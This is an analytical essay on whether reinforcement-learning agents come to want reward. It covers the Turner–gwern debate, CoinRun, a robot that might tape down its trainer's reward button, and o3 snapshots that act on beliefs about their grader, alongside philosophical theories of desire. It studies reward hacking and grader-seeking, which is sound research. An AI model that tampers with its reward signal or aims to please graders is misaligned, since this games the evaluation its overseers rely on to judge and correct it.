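Turner limited his 2022 essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. gwern argues that the agents that matter are those that do use one, because they can predict the results of their actions and plan. An agent that plans can change course as soon as it learns that the reward has moved, so it will outscore an agent that has to wait for its old behaviour to fail, and training will favour it. One reader objected that this holds only if the agent's predictions stay accurate for unusual plans, nothing in the environment exploits its errors, and no set of habits does as well with less computation. gwern replied that habits are at least as vulnerable to errors and opponents.

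Turner agrees that an agent optimizes reward if it decides mainly by searching for the plan with the most reward. He and gwern still disagree about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games by searching through possible moves. gwern holds that its target is the reward for winning, while Turner holds that the system as a whole doesn't optimize for reward. They may disagree because AlphaZero's search usually stops before the game ends, and a trained network then estimates how good the position is.

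The same difference could matter a great deal for a robot that plans. Suppose it compares putting a piece of rubbish in the bin with taping down the trainer's button. If it scores each plan by counting the presses it predicts, taping the button will score much higher. If it uses an estimate learned from scenes of rubbish and bins, it may score taping badly because the rubbish is still on the floor. Only the first scoring method makes the robot aim for presses. A planner that relied on the critic from CoinRun would likewise have headed for the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. The experimenter therefore has to find out how an agent scores plans it has never tried, as well as whether it plans.

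A neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine goes further than gwern and expects any sufficiently capable planner to optimize reward. He thinks people already do this, but badly. Many people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. Turner's side explains this by saying that they value their families, not reward. The neuroscientist thinks they refuse because imagining an abandoned family is so unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasures they expect from the machine. Both explanations predict a refusal, so observing one doesn't show which is right.

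It would be risky to apply either explanation to a language model. Another critic of Turner doubts that people are purely reinforcement learners, and if they aren't, their indifference to reward is weak evidence about systems that are. Commentators also disagree about whether language models plan in the relevant sense. gwern believes that they do even before reinforcement learning, while the neuroscientist accepts Turner's classification of them as model-free learners. Similar procedures can also have opposite results in different learners. Schulz's yoked copies lost little or nothing, while the yoked dogs lost the ability to escape.

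### Working back from grader-seeking to its cause

We also cannot infer which process produced an agent from the fact that it follows its beliefs about the grader. The later o3 snapshots followed those beliefs more than the earlier ones did, but we would expect this whether reward strengthened reasoning about graders because it was active, because it was useful, or both.

Both the literal active-cognition rule and REINFORCE predict that reasoning will spread if it improves scores and already occurs in most episodes, so its spread can't show which process was at work.

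The earlier comparison of useful and idle remarks could distinguish the two accounts of the process, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary whether reasoning about the grader was useful. They measured what the snapshots had become. Their result is good evidence for the desire account on the tasks they tested, but it is compatible with either account of the process.

### If desire is part of reward learning

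Some philosophers reject the separation we have drawn so far between an agent's desires and the process that trains it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's view that to desire something is to constitute it as a reward. By a reward they mean whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, Juan desired the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. He can have this desire while asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organized. Representing her approval would help to produce a learning signal, much as flipping a switch lights a bulb.

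According to the main alternative, the action theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. The reward theory doesn't imply that he does, since turning on a radio needn't trigger any learning in him.

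If the reward theory is right, evidence about credit assignment bears directly on desire. An experimenter who discovered what sets off learning in a rat would have discovered what the rat wants, even if the rat never acts on that desire. Schroeder locates the human reward system in the dopamine circuits of the midbrain, so the dispute over dopamine would be partly about desire. If dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, as Jeong and colleagues propose, a burst of it may not show that the animal wanted anything. Pober acknowledges their challenge but thinks the prediction-error model survives it.

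The theory supports the desire account less than it might seem to. Juan wants his partner's approval, not the learning signal that her approval produces. If we treat the trainer and the button as the robot's reward system, the robot wants rubbish in the bin, because that triggers the learning. A system would desire reward in the sense used here only if the prospect of reward itself triggered learning.

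The theory is even harder to apply to a language model. Juan's reward system works on his own representations of what is happening, whereas a grader is a separate program that scores the model's output. A defender of the theory has to count the grader as part of the agent or accept that the model has no desires of the kind the theory describes. Developers also usually stop updating a model's weights before they release it. If desires depend on a process that can still produce learning, they would disappear when the updates stop, although the model would behave as before. The network with a memory in gwern's example may be an exception, because it keeps learning from rewards while its weights stay fixed.

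Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks they chose the wrong ones. The system tracks both received and expected reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with received reward. Pober first raises doubts with the case of Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted them all along. Pober identifies desire with expected reward instead, so Marge starts to want frog legs only once her reward system predicts that she will find them rewarding.

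The choice between these accounts affects what we say about addiction, in which the reward system keeps predicting more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder regard this as an error of prediction that leaves the addict's desires unchanged, and conclude that addiction can reduce a person's responsibility. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is itself the desire, so their argument fails.

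In CoinRun, the three theories would attribute different desires to the same agent, if we count the training program as its reward system. The original reward theory implies that the agent wanted the coin, because only the coin produced reward. Pober's version implies that it wanted to be beside the end wall, because its critic predicted the most reward there. The action theory implies that it wanted to reach the end of the level, because that is what it was disposed to do. The last two nearly agree here, but they would differ more if the critic had predicted the most reward in one place while the agent ran to another.

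On the action theory, the late o3 snapshot wanted the grader's approval to the extent that it acted on its beliefs about how to get it, whatever process gave it that disposition. The belief test is therefore the direct evidence of what it wanted, and credit assignment is only background. The simplest version of the theory also implies that a robot with a fixed habit of using the bin desires full bins, which is the same problem as with the man with the radios. A more careful version defines desire as a disposition to do what one *believes* will bring about the outcome. This excludes the fixed habit, since the robot would keep using the bin whatever it believed.

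In slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agency, de Font Reaulx describes the difficulty as a conflict between two demands on reward. It should be simple enough to match an innate signal that drives learning, and it should also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. An experimenter who reports that an agent "wants reward" should therefore specify which role the experiment measured. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for a food that had become unpleasant, which is evidence about what they were trying to achieve. Steinberg and colleagues provided evidence about the signal that drives learning when they used a laser to make rats learn about a light they would otherwise have mostly ignored.
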